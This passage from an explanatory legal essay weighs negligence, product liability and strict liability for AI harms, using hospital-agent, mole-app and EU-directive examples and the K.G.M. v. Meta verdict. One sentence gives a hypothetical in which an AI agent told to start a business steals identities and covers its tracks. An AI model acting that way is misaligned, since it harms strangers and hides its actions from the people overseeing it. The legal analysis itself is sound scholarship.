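Abungu's term for these decisions, "abstraction choices", comes from *Deconstructing Design Decisions* (Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, 2024), which uses it in a narrower sense. In computer science, abstraction means describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and how one becomes the other, so that people can use it without knowing how it works inside. The paper gives the example of a coffee maker, where the designer's choice of whether to build in a grinder determines whether the designer or the user is responsible for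 the grind.

Selbst and colleagues apply this to tumour-detection software trained only on evenly lit images. If the developer describes the input as just "images", a doctor has no reason to worry about the lighting, but if the description specifies even lighting, the doctor becomes responsible for checking it. The developer probably chose the description for engineering or business reasons, or never thought about it, yet it affects who looks careless when a badly lit image leads to a missed cancer.

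Selbst and colleagues want courts to uncover and judge such choices rather than accept the finished product as given. They don't say that the developer should then lose. In the tumour case, they allow that perhaps neither the developer nor the doctor could have foreseen the lighting problem, in which case neither would be at fault. Abungu adds the claim that doubt should favour the injured person, and that claim needs its own support.

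Part of that support comes from cases in which courts shifted the burden of proof because the defendant's conduct had left the plaintiff without evidence. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired carelessly towards a third man, who could not tell whose shot had hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw how it happened, and the court made the motel prove that its failings had not caused the deaths. In both cases, however, the defendants' carelessness was already established, and only causation was in doubt. They are therefore a useful but loose analogy for Abungu's proposal, which would help plaintiffs at an earlier stage, before anyone has shown that choosing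 an opaque model was careless.

Critics could also say that unpredictability is inherent in systems this complex. Abungu replies that developers could reduce it considerably by making more reflective choices, and that ignoring known risks is itself a choice. This is reasonable, but it implies that some unpredictability would remain whatever the developer did, and a developer can fairly be blamed only for the part it could have removed. Abungu also gives companies little credit for funding interpretability research, which tries to explain how models work inside, because they treat it as secondary to performance.

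Kim (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency*, supports part of this argument from the perspective of European law. Kim warns that lawmakers and judges who treat AI as an autonomous black box may underestimate how much people can do to prevent harm. But Kim thinks liability is hard to assign mainly because many people's conduct contributes to the harm. This makes it harder to identify a single company that chose opacity. One company may choose the transformer, another may connect it to patient records, and a hospital may decide what to use it for.

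### A duty that doesn't depend on the details

Abungu would keep the law as it is where it already favours plaintiffs, make duty depend on broad categories of harm, and leave breach and proximate cause to juries. Because states decide duty differently, the proposal would affect some states much more than others.

| How courts decide duty | Examples | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| They in effect assume that the harm was foreseeable | Oregon | None |
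| They presume a duty, but reasons of policy or principle can displace it | Iowa, Nebraska | Accept only extraordinary reasons, such as national security or serious danger to other people |
| They examine the facts of each case closely | New York | Find a duty whenever a developer's agent injures someone through misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended) |

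The rule covers only personal injury claims against developers of agents that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. Abungu counts OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent among these. The rule is limited to personal injury because tort law has long protected people's bodies more strongly than their money. It probably does not cover the pharmacy's chatbot, which only answers questions, and it certainly does not cover the pharmacy chain unless the chain also developed the model.

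Abungu considers an objection from the torts scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful, because nobody can guard against what they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that foreseeability would still matter, since the jury would consider it when deciding breach and proximate cause. That answer is sound, but it also means the rule would take little away from defendants. A developer that lost on duty could still argue at the proximate-cause stage that the chain of events was unforeseeable, as a Florida company can under *McCain*. Abungu acknowledges that the argument about design choices also has implications for proximate cause, but leaves that stage alone because juries seem to treat both sides fairly there.

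The proposed duty also does not depend on how opaque the agent is. The plaintiff would not have to trace the injury to any particular design choice, so a developer would owe the same duty whether its agent was perfectly readable or unreadable. Abungu suggests that the reform may encourage companies to use more transparent models, but they could be rewarded for doing so only through the jury's decision on breach.

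The rule would get more cases to a jury. Kentucky's courts gave up the detailed approach to duty mainly because judges were granting defendants summary judgment too often. For an injured person in New York, reaching a jury could matter more than any refinement in the later stages.

### Who could have found out

Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking who was in a position to discover the danger. People predict one another's behaviour by imagining what the other person thinks and wants, and they often go wrong when they do the same with software that talks like a person. Rane describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise wolves but had learned to recognise snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs were standing in snow. A user who had watched it identify fifty wolves would have had no reason to expect trouble with the next one,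 but its makers could have found the fault by testing it on photographs of wolves without snow.

Developers have the data, computing power and access to run such tests. But Rane argues that they have little reason to, since they want to launch quickly and bad results are embarrassing. They may also fear that the results will be used as evidence against them. The paradox in her title is that those best able to foresee the harm have the least incentive to look for it.

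OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, release some safety results with new models, so Rane overstates the secrecy when she writes that the makers of the leading closed models publish no tests of how their systems could go wrong. Her point about users still holds, because a hospital can't tell from a developer's general test results how a model will handle the hospital's own patients.

Her remedy is a set of presumptions, which regulators or courts would treat as true until a company proved otherwise. Two are for regulators:

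- People will mistakenly attribute human qualities to AI systems, including a human understanding of cause and effect. Developers should therefore test how people respond to their systems and publish the results.
- Developers need incentives to test for safety and share what they find. These could be legal requirements or, in low-risk or exceptional cases, protection from liability.

The other two are for courts:

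- AI behaves differently from people, and less predictably.
- Nobody should use AI for decisions that carry a significant possibility of harm to people.

Companies that make or use AI would have to rebut the presumptions in court. Rane lists several kinds of evidence that would help. A company could publish a detailed analysis of the model's behaviour, including its likely failures. It could show that independent testers had tried the model on a representative sample of its real uses. It could let outsiders verify the data and code behind the tests, in confidence if needed to protect trade secrets. And it could show that someone had reviewed the model again before anyone put it to a new use.

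Rane compares this with *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that helps plaintiffs who were hurt by something under the defendant's control. The comparison is imperfect because the doctrine applies to accidents that don't ordinarily happen without carelessness, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. Even a carefully built model makes mistakes, so a single mistake is poor evidence of carelessness.

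The presumptions also don't match the evidence that would rebut them. Most of the evidence on Rane's list concerns openness, whereas a court needs to know whether using the system was reasonable. Suppose a developer publishes an honest and thorough study showing that its agent wrongly delays one urgent operation in fifty. The developer has been open, but selling the agent to hospitals without safeguards might still be careless. The list also includes no comparison with human performance, although the agent may make fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces.

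### The duty to test, and what custom excuses

The idea that a company must investigate its own product is older than language models. Clarence Borel worked with asbestos insulation for more than thirty years and died of asbestos disease. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corp.* (1973), the manufacturers argued that they could not have foreseen the danger to insulation workers. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying Texas law, upheld the verdict against them. It held that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product, which means keeping up with the research and running tests in proportion to the danger. The evidence suggested that none of the manufacturers had tested how their insulation affected the workers who installed it.

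Although Borel won under product liability law rather than negligence, the court's reasoning is useful in negligence cases too, because he claimed that the manufacturers had failed to warn him and the court asked what they could have foreseen. A developer held to the same standard would be treated as knowing whatever competent testing would have revealed. Opacity makes the duty to test heavier because, as Rane observes, the only way to find out what a model has learned is to study how it behaves. A developer that skips the tests can't make up for it by reading the code.

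*Borel* doesn't make a company responsible for everything it failed to discover. The makers of a hospital-scheduling agent should obviously test it with emergencies, missing records, and two critical patients who need the same operating room. But if a patient died because of a combination that no sensible test would have included, the family could not rely on *Borel*. The case also concerns manufacturers, whereas a hospital that buys an agent need only check it as a reasonable hospital would, which is usually less than an expert developer could do.

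Developers may reply that everyone in the industry builds models this way. Judge Hand rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost coal barges in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Their masters would have heard the storm warnings and taken shelter if they had had working radio receivers, but hardly any tug companies supplied them. Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Abungu likewise gives little weight to developers all using the same methods.

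The radio receivers in *The T.J. Hooper* existed, worked and were cheap. The case helps a plaintiff who can name an available precaution, even if no competitor had adopted it. For an AI system, that precaution could well be a test or a human check. It could be a more transparent model only if one exists that does the job.

### Whether a readable model would do the same job

When the task is to make predictions from a table of data, there is often a readable alternative to an opaque model. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) predicted which pneumonia patients would die, using a model that doctors could read as a set of graphs. It was about as accurate as less readable methods. The graphs showed that the model rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk. In the records these patients had died less often, because doctors had sent them straight to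 intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat at home would have put them in danger. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Abungu cites, argues that companies should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards.

If a readable model performs as well as an opaque one, a company probably should not benefit from having chosen the opaque one. The choice is harder when the readable model is less accurate. Imagine that an opaque model misses 40 of every 1,000 heart attacks and a readable one misses 60. If doctors who can see the readable model's reasons correct 30 of its mistakes, and can correct none of the opaque model's, the readable model leaves 30 patients undiagnosed instead of 40. If they correct only ten, it leaves 50, and the opaque model is safer.

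None of the alternatives that Abungu names could replace a large language model across its range of uses. A decision tree can't discuss a contract or summarise a surgeon's notes. Abungu accepts that developers often reject the simpler designs because they are less accurate or harder to scale. Rane's history of the field supports the same conclusion. Researchers once tried to write all the knowledge an AI system would need into it by hand, and failed because situations kept arising that they hadn't covered. Research into the inner workings of large models has not yet made them as easy to understand as the simpler designs.

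Product liability courts have dealt with a similar problem. According to Selbst and colleagues, the most important factor in whether a design is defective is whether a reasonable alternative was available. In *Rider v. Township of Freehold*, a New Jersey case about a driver who died when his BMW hit a utility pole, experts described ways to strengthen the car's frame and floor, and the jury awarded just under $7 million. A plaintiff who complains only that a convertible is less safe than a full-size car has a much harder case, because the same complaint would make all convertibles defective. The Third Restatement rejects such claims, although some courts disagree. Complaining that a language model is opaque is much like complaining about convertibles in this way, because opacity is a feature of language models in general.

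For language models, the choice that matters is usually whether to use one for a particular job, and with what safeguards. A lookup table can't replace a general chatbot, but a pharmacy chain can use one instead of a chatbot to answer questions about doses of children's painkillers, because the correct dose depends mainly on the child's weight. A short form that asked for the weight and looked up the dose would have protected the girl, and any pharmacist could have checked how it worked.

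Focusing on deployment also shifts some of the responsibility to the company that deploys the model. The pharmacy chain had no control over how transformers work, but it decided to let one answer dosing questions. In their tumour example, Selbst and colleagues assume that the software is accurate enough for its use to be reasonable, and note that otherwise the hospital might be to blame instead of the doctor. Abungu's rule covers only developers, so it leaves the decision to deploy a model under ordinary negligence law.

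Ordinary negligence law can already count opacity against a company to some extent. A company that can't tell how its system will behave in unfamiliar situations has more reason to suspect undiscovered faults. That raises P, the probability of harm in the Hand formula, which makes tests and human checks worth more. Any benefit from the opaque design's greater accuracy still counts in the company's favour.

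### A hospital's scheduling agent

Abungu gives the example of a hospital that lets an AI agent schedule treatments and assign operating rooms. The agent wrongly moves a critical heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The family sues the developer.

In New York today, the developer would say that it had designed the agent to make hospital logistics efficient, that the error came from an unusual interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data, and that no reasonable developer could have predicted it. Abungu thinks this could end the case before trial. In Iowa the developer might argue instead that a broad duty would threaten the social benefits of AI in healthcare. Under Abungu's rule both arguments would fail. The family would establish duty by showing that the developer's agent had malfunctioned, say, and that someone had suffered a personal injury. They would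 still have to prove everything else, and the evidence might look like this:

| Element | What the family must prove | How the developer might respond |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | A reasonable developer would have tested the agent with emergencies, or stopped it from delaying critical patients on its own | It ran suitable tests, or the precaution would have delayed other patients |
| Cause in fact | The precaution would have prevented the delay, and prompt surgery would probably have saved the patient | The test would not have revealed the fault, or the patient would have died anyway |
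| Proximate cause | Death from delayed surgery is one of the risks that made the omission careless | The hospital had altered the agent so heavily that the failure was no longer the developer's responsibility |
| Damage | The patient died | Usually none |

The best precaution for the family to propose is probably a fixed rule that the agent can't move a critical patient down the list without a surgeon's approval. People can see why the rule would help without understanding how the agent works. If the agent proposes 300 such moves a year, and each takes five minutes of a surgeon's time at $400 an hour, the rule costs $10,000 a year. With a death counted as a $5 million loss, the rule is worth having if a reasonable developer would have estimated a yearly chance of more than one in 500 of a death that the rule would prevent.

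The developer might answer that it supplied this safeguard and the hospital switched it off. The family would then do better to sue the hospital, which clearly owed its patient a duty of care even without Abungu's rule.

Rane's presumptions cover those who use AI as well as those who create it, so they would apply to both companies. Both would have to justify letting the agent make decisions that can kill. Independent tests on realistic operating-room schedules would help them, but tests on outpatient appointments would not help much. A hospital that bought the agent for its clinics and later moved it to surgery would need to show that someone had reviewed the new use.

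The two proposals differ most when there is no evidence. If nobody tested the agent on an emergency, under Abungu's rule the family would still have to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have done so. Under Rane's presumptions, the developer would have to justify selling the agent without that test.

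## The case for liability without proof of knowledge

Rane's presumptions would still let a developer win by showing that it had behaved reasonably, a defense that strict liability would not allow. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, gives the example of tiger owners, who in many places are liable for any injuries their tigers cause, whatever precautions they took. If similar rules applied to AI, courts could stop asking what a company knew about its model.

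A hypothetical company sells an app that uses a photograph to tell people whether a mole needs a doctor's attention. The company trained the model itself and tested it on 50,000 photographs, but never compared its accuracy across phone brands. One brand automatically smooths skin in pictures, which removes the ragged edge that often marks a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The app tells a woman with that phone that her mole is harmless. When she sees a doctor a year later, the cancer has spread.

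### Reasons to stop asking

The woman knows little beyond what the app told her, while the company knows which photographs it tested, which phones took them, and whether any engineer suggested comparing phones. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on AI governance, calls proof of negligence or defect "an impossible burden" when the evidence is inside developers' labs. If nobody ran a test, discovery can't produce its results, so her expert would have to work out what the test would have shown, using a version of the model that the company may since have replaced.

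Fault can sometimes be proved without access to a system's data. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), points out that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data. Fault is harder to infer from a missed melanoma because careful doctors miss some too, and *res ipsa loquitur* fits AI errors badly for the same reason.

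Strict liability would also change what the company gains by investigating. Suppose the phone problem causes three late diagnoses a year, each a loss of $400,000, and phone tests costing $300,000 a year would prevent two of them. The tests would prevent $800,000 of harm, so they are worth running. But if only one victim in five can prove negligence, the company expects to pay $240,000 a year in damages without the tests, and it saves money by not running them. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $1.2 million without the tests, or $400,000 plus the $300,000 for testing, so it runs them. Nobody has to prove in court what the tests would have found. This calculation assumes that victims sue, and a woman who never learns that the app misread her photograph won't.

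Weil (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that negligence courts also examine too few of a defendant's choices. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, a court considers whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to likewise check whether an AI company used established safety techniques, but not whether it should have built that kind of system at all. Choi is more hopeful about negligence law because he thinks a court could fault the decision to release a volatile system. If Weil is right about how courts behave in practice, only strict liability would make companies pay for the harm that decision causes.

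### American proposals

Weil would use the existing rule on abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Under section 20 of the Third Restatement, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Weil thinks training frontier models (the most capable ones) is clearly not in common usage, because it takes so much computing power. It is harder to show that the risk is great enough. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, supports applying the doctrine to AI but concedes that it has traditionally covered injury and property damage, not stolen data or lost money.

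State legislatures could settle the matter by statute. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill, would declare frontier AI development abnormally dangerous. It would exempt independent deployers and make developers liable only for catastrophes, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year, so it would not help the woman with melanoma.

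A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, SB 358, would cover smaller harms. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals strangers' identities and covers its tracks. The victims would have to show that the conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. If they did, the developer would be liable regardless of what it knew.

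In *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, Sharkey (2024) prefers product liability, the body of law on defective goods. Judges extended it to cars and mass-produced goods partly by asking who could prevent the harm most cheaply. For the mole app, that is plainly the company. Sharkey also values lawsuits for the information they produce while regulators don't yet understand a technology well enough to write good rules, as happened with fracking. In the later *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey oppose a single rule for all AI and would apply negligence in some settings and product or strict liability in others. They also think opacity is less of an obstacle than many scholars suppose, because a court can judge a company's conduct or a product's design without knowing how the model reached its output.

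At least one proposal would make knowledge matter more. In April 2026 OpenAI backed an Illinois bill that would limit suits against developers over catastrophic harm unless the developer caused it intentionally or recklessly, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). Victims would then have to prove more about the developer's state of mind than negligence law requires.

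### How the EU's new directive works

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", which would have left products launched that day under neither set of rules. A correction in May 2026 changed this to "after 8 December".

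If the woman bought the app in Germany in 2027, her claim would go roughly as follows.

The app is a product because the directive's definition includes software. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) reports that recital 13 treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. If the company had licensed the model instead of training it, the model's developer could also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. A pharmacy that sold the app under its own name would also count as a manufacturer, but a hospital that only used it would not.

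The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data not used for work. Someone who loses only money, for instance because a model wrongly rejected their loan application, cannot claim under it.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including how people will foreseeably use the product and whether it keeps learning after launch. If the product's purpose is to prevent harm, as the app's is, the court also considers any failure to prevent it. The company's knowledge is irrelevant at this stage.

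The company might object that it supplied faulty information rather than a faulty product. In *Krone* (2021), a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The mole app is different because the software itself misread her photograph. A chatbot that repeats bad general advice is more like the newspaper.

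Once a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and present it in an understandable form. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. This rule matters more in Europe than it would in America, because many European courts have had little power to order disclosure.

The claimant must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court presumes a defect if the company withholds evidence it should disclose, if the product breaches a safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. Once the claimant proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if defects of that kind typically cause such damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult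 even after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states, including Germany and Italy, had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no visible progress. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot enforce the directive itself against a private company.

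The directive leaves negligence claims to national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in AI cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules and a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act was enough. For now, the product directive does not help a patient who sues a hospital for careless use of someone else's model to prove the claim.

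### How knowledge comes back in

Under the new directive's development-risk defence, a company can still escape liability if it proves that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow the defect to be discovered. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the Court of Justice held that similar words in the old directive meant the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what companies in the industry usually knew.

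The app's maker would fail that test. Anyone could have found the fault by photographing one mole with several phones, and it would be no excuse that competitors hadn't tried. People can probably discover most faults in opaque models by running them, even if nobody can explain the faults. Companies may argue that a fault triggered by one photograph in a billion is undiscoverable in practice, and the directive does not specify how much searching a court should assume. The defence also depends on what was known throughout the period when the product was under the manufacturer's control, including any time when the manufacturer could still update it. A company that keeps updating its app therefore probably can't rely only on the state of scientific knowledge at launch.

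Courts applying the defence also have to decide how specifically to describe the risk. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients in England had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some blood carried the virus, but for part of the period no test could show which bags. The High Court rejected the defence because the risk was known, even if nobody could detect the virus in a particular bag. By that reasoning, a company that knows its model makes unexplained errors could not use the defence merely because it couldn't predict which answers would be wrong.

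The defence varies by country. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, Hungary limits it for medicines, and Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products.

In American product law, knowledge matters most in claims about warnings. The Third Restatement's 1998 volume on product liability requires warnings only about foreseeable risks. New Jersey's Supreme Court had gone further in *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), holding asbestos makers liable for failing to warn even of dangers that nobody could have discovered. Two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories*, it confined *Beshada* to its facts. Knowledge still mattered under *Feldman*, but the drug manufacturer, as the party with the evidence, had to prove that it could not have known of the danger.

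Design claims used to be stricter. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that the 1998 Restatement moved them to a "risk-utility" test closer to negligence. The jury weighs the cost of a proposed alternative design against the foreseeable risks it would remove, much as in the Hand formula. Some courts have assumed knowledge instead of requiring proof of it. In *Phillips v. Kimwood Machine Co.* (1974), Oregon's Supreme Court assumed the manufacturer knew of the danger and asked whether a reasonable manufacturer would still have sold the machine.

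### One missed melanoma under three sets of rules

The result for the woman depends on why the app failed as well as on the law that applies.

| Why the app missed the melanoma | Negligence | US product liability | The EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| It misreads pictures from one brand of phone, and nobody had compared phones | She wins if a reasonable company would have compared them | She has a good case if the court treats the app as a product, because training on pictures from more phones was a practical alternative | She very likely wins, because the fault was discoverable |
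| It misses one melanoma in 200, for no reason anyone can find | She probably loses if that rate was reasonable for the job | She probably loses on design, but may win on warnings if the company hid the rate | It depends on whether users were entitled to expect better; the development-risk defence probably fails |
| No doctor at the time knew that this kind of mole could be cancerous | She loses | She loses in most states | She probably loses, except perhaps where the defence doesn't exist, as in Finland |

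The directive helps her most in the top row. In a negligence trial, the lawyers would argue over whether the company had any reason to suspect a problem with phones. Under the directive, that question is irrelevant, because the company must pay for a discoverable defect even if a reasonable company would have missed it.

American law is less certain, partly because courts haven't agreed that AI models are products. The Florida court in *Garcia* treated a chatbot app as a product, but only for claims about the app's design, not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) offers model legislation to settle whether AI models are products.

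### Objections

Critics say that strict liability would discourage useful products. Suppose the mole app leads to 30 early diagnoses a year that would otherwise have come too late, and causes three late diagnoses. Under strict liability, the company would pay for the three late diagnoses but earn only the price of the app from the 30 early ones. If that price is low, the company might withdraw the app, leaving users as a group worse off. Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will have ample reason to invest even after paying for the harm, just as steelmakers can pay for their pollution. This reply works where customers will pay a price that covers the harm, but it is less convincing for a cheap app that mostly benefits people who would never have paid much for it. The directive avoids some of the problem because it imposes liability only for defective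 products, and a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

Another objection is that strict liability would greatly increase duplicate insurance. Geistfeld observes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that many victims already have health insurance. If the app's maker must also insure against their injuries, customers pay for overlapping cover through both their health premiums and the price of the app. Geistfeld concludes that even if strict liability made products safer, it could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off unless the gain in safety exceeded the extra cost of insurance. Health insurers can often recover their payments from whoever is liable, which reduces the duplication but adds legal costs. The objection is therefore strongest for small, common injuries that other insurance already covers.

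No insurance policy could cover the loss from a catastrophe. In a talk summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil proposed requiring developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous, with punitive damages to address the risks that nobody can insure. Courts would have to award those damages in cases over smaller accidents, because a large enough catastrophe might leave no company to pay them or court to order payment.

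The last moral objection is that strict liability ignores whether a company did wrong, which a negligence verdict has to establish. A company that tested its app on 200 phones would be treated like one that tested it on none, provided both caused the same injury. Owen describes foreseeability as the moral thread of negligence law, which suggests what would be lost. Supporters can answer that someone has to bear the cost of the cancer even if nobody did wrong, and that it is fairer to charge the company that profits from the app than the woman who trusted it. Strict liability needn't replace blame either, since the EU directive and the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill both leave negligence claims available, and an American plaintiff who wants punitive damages would still have to show what the company's managers knew.

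## What court records show about what companies knew

In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a Los Angeles jury had to decide in March 2026 what the companies behind Instagram and YouTube knew about their products. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said the two platforms had addicted her as a child, and her lawyers based much of their case on the companies' internal documents. Outsiders seldom see such documents unless somebody leaks them or a court makes the company hand them over, so trials like this one provide some of the best public evidence of what companies know.

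Some court records show that a company's staff had noticed a harm, which helps a plaintiff prove that the company foresaw the injury. Others show that the staff couldn't explain how the company's own system worked, which the company might use to argue that nobody could have foreseen the injury.

### The documents in *K.G.M. v. Meta*

K.G.M. told the jury that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine and was on social media "all day long", according to Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*. She blamed infinite scroll (a feed with no end), autoplay, constant notifications, algorithmic recommendations and beauty filters, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). She said these features made her use the apps compulsively and left her with anxiety, depression and body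 dysmorphia (a distorted view of one's own appearance). She also sued TikTok and Snap, which settled before the trial. The court chose her case as a bellwether, or test, for others. Rossini (2026), in *Big tech has defeated everything for 30 years*, puts the number of plaintiffs in the connected cases at about 1,600.

Several of these features aren't opaque. Any engineer at Meta could explain how an endless feed works. The recommendation algorithms are learned models, but K.G.M. mainly had to prove that the companies knew, or should have found out, what their products did to children. A company has to study its users to learn that, because reading the code wouldn't reveal it.

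The Law Society of Ireland's *Social media on trial* lists documents that, according to press reports, the plaintiff's lawyers put to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In 2019, a senior executive had raised concerns with Zuckerberg and others about how the company checked users' ages. In a study that Instagram commissioned the same year, teenagers described their relationship with the app in terms that suggested compulsion. A 2018 presentation discussed keeping underage users on the platform, although Meta's policy prohibited them. Rossini adds that Meta employees had compared the platform's effects to pushing drugs and gambling.

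One warning closely matches K.G.M.'s own case. According to internal documents described in a Fox News opinion piece, 18 experts inside Meta warned that beauty filters imitating plastic surgery harmed teenage girls and could contribute to body dysmorphia, and Zuckerberg allowed the filters anyway. K.G.M. had used the filters as a girl and said she had suffered from body dysmorphia. Because the warning identified a feature, a group of users and an injury, it is much better evidence of what Meta could have foreseen or changed than a remark comparing Instagram to drugs.

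Zuckerberg's answer was partly about motive. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) quotes testimony in which he said that safety had always been a priority and that people who have a bad experience on an app will stop using it. That is a reason to doubt that Meta wanted to harm anyone, but it doesn't show that Meta was unaware of harm. His argument also fits compulsive use poorly, since people with a compulsion often don't stop.

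The science is less settled than the documents might suggest. Rossini notes that large studies have found only small average links between social media use and lower well-being. The psychologist Amy Orben, who has worked on such studies, cautions that the averages may hide severe harm to some young users, particularly girls aged 12 to 15. A company that looked only at averages could honestly conclude that its app was nearly harmless. Meta would find that harder to claim if its own researchers had identified teenage girls as especially at risk.

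### The verdict form, question by question

The jury completed a separate *Verdict Form* (Superior Court of California, 2026) for Meta and for YouTube. The two forms contain the same seven questions, apart from the company's name, and the jury answered yes to every question on both.

| Question | What the jury decided about each company | What it had to find about knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It was negligent in designing or operating its platform | Nothing separate, though reasonable care depends on foreseeable risk |
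| 2 | That negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. | Nothing |
| 3 | It knew or reasonably should have known that the platform was dangerous, or likely to be, when a minor used it in a reasonably foreseeable way | Actual or constructive knowledge of the danger |
| 4 | It knew or reasonably should have known that users would not realise the danger | Actual or constructive knowledge of users' ignorance |
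| 5 | It did not adequately warn of the danger | Nothing |
| 6 | A reasonable platform designer or operator would have warned users or told them how to use the platform safely | Nothing separate |
| 7 | The failure to warn was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. | Nothing |

The first two questions concern negligent design or operation, and the other five concern failure to warn. K.G.M. needed to win on only one of these claims, so the jurors could move on to the *Verdict Form* for damages if they answered yes to Question 2 or Question 7.

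The signed verdict forms show that the jury found both companies negligent in design or operation, and TPI Media Group correctly reported seven yes answers for each company. Some summaries get this wrong. Chakraborty writes in *Jury Verdict* that the jury found neither company negligent in design or operation, which would mean the whole award was based on the missing warnings. The error matters to anyone using the case as a guide, because a company can respond to a failure-to-warn verdict by adding a warning, but a design verdict may require it to change the product.

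A more common mistake is to say the jury found that the companies "knew", as Huamani and Ortutay did for the Associated Press and as the ABA Journal also did. For each company, Question 3 used the words "know or should it reasonably have known", which Yuan (2026) keeps in *Meta, YouTube must pay $6m in Calif. damages over youth's mental health*. One juror could have answered yes because executives had read the research, and another because they should have asked for more of it, so the answer proves constructive knowledge but not actual knowledge.

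Question 3 also describes the danger broadly. It doesn't mention depression, body dysmorphia or endless feeds, so jurors could agree that Instagram was dangerous to minors without agreeing on what the danger was. This wording is much closer to the broad reading of foreseeability than to the narrow one, as Rossini had expected before the verdict.

The damages form comes closer to a finding about actual knowledge. The jury found by clear and convincing evidence that each company acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". In California, malice requires an intention to injure or a knowing disregard of people's safety, oppression also requires knowing disregard, and fraud means deliberately deceiving someone or concealing a fact from them. Whichever of the three the jurors had in mind, they must have thought somebody at each company knew something important. The form doesn't record which of the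 three applied, what the person knew, or when they knew it.

The jury set K.G.M.'s damages at $3 million and assigned 70 per cent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 per cent to YouTube. After a short second phase, it added $3 million in punitive damages, split the same way. Meta's total was $4.2 million and YouTube's was $1.8 million.

Only nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each question. Huamani and Ortutay report that two jurors disagreed with the other ten throughout on whether the companies should be liable, and that the majority took nine days and more than 40 hours to reach its verdict. We can't tell from the votes why the two dissented. They may have accepted that Meta knew of a danger but doubted that Instagram had caused this woman's problems, which was a large part of the defence. Meta pointed to her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social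 media as the cause. YouTube said its data showed that she averaged about a minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos.

### The June ruling and the appeals

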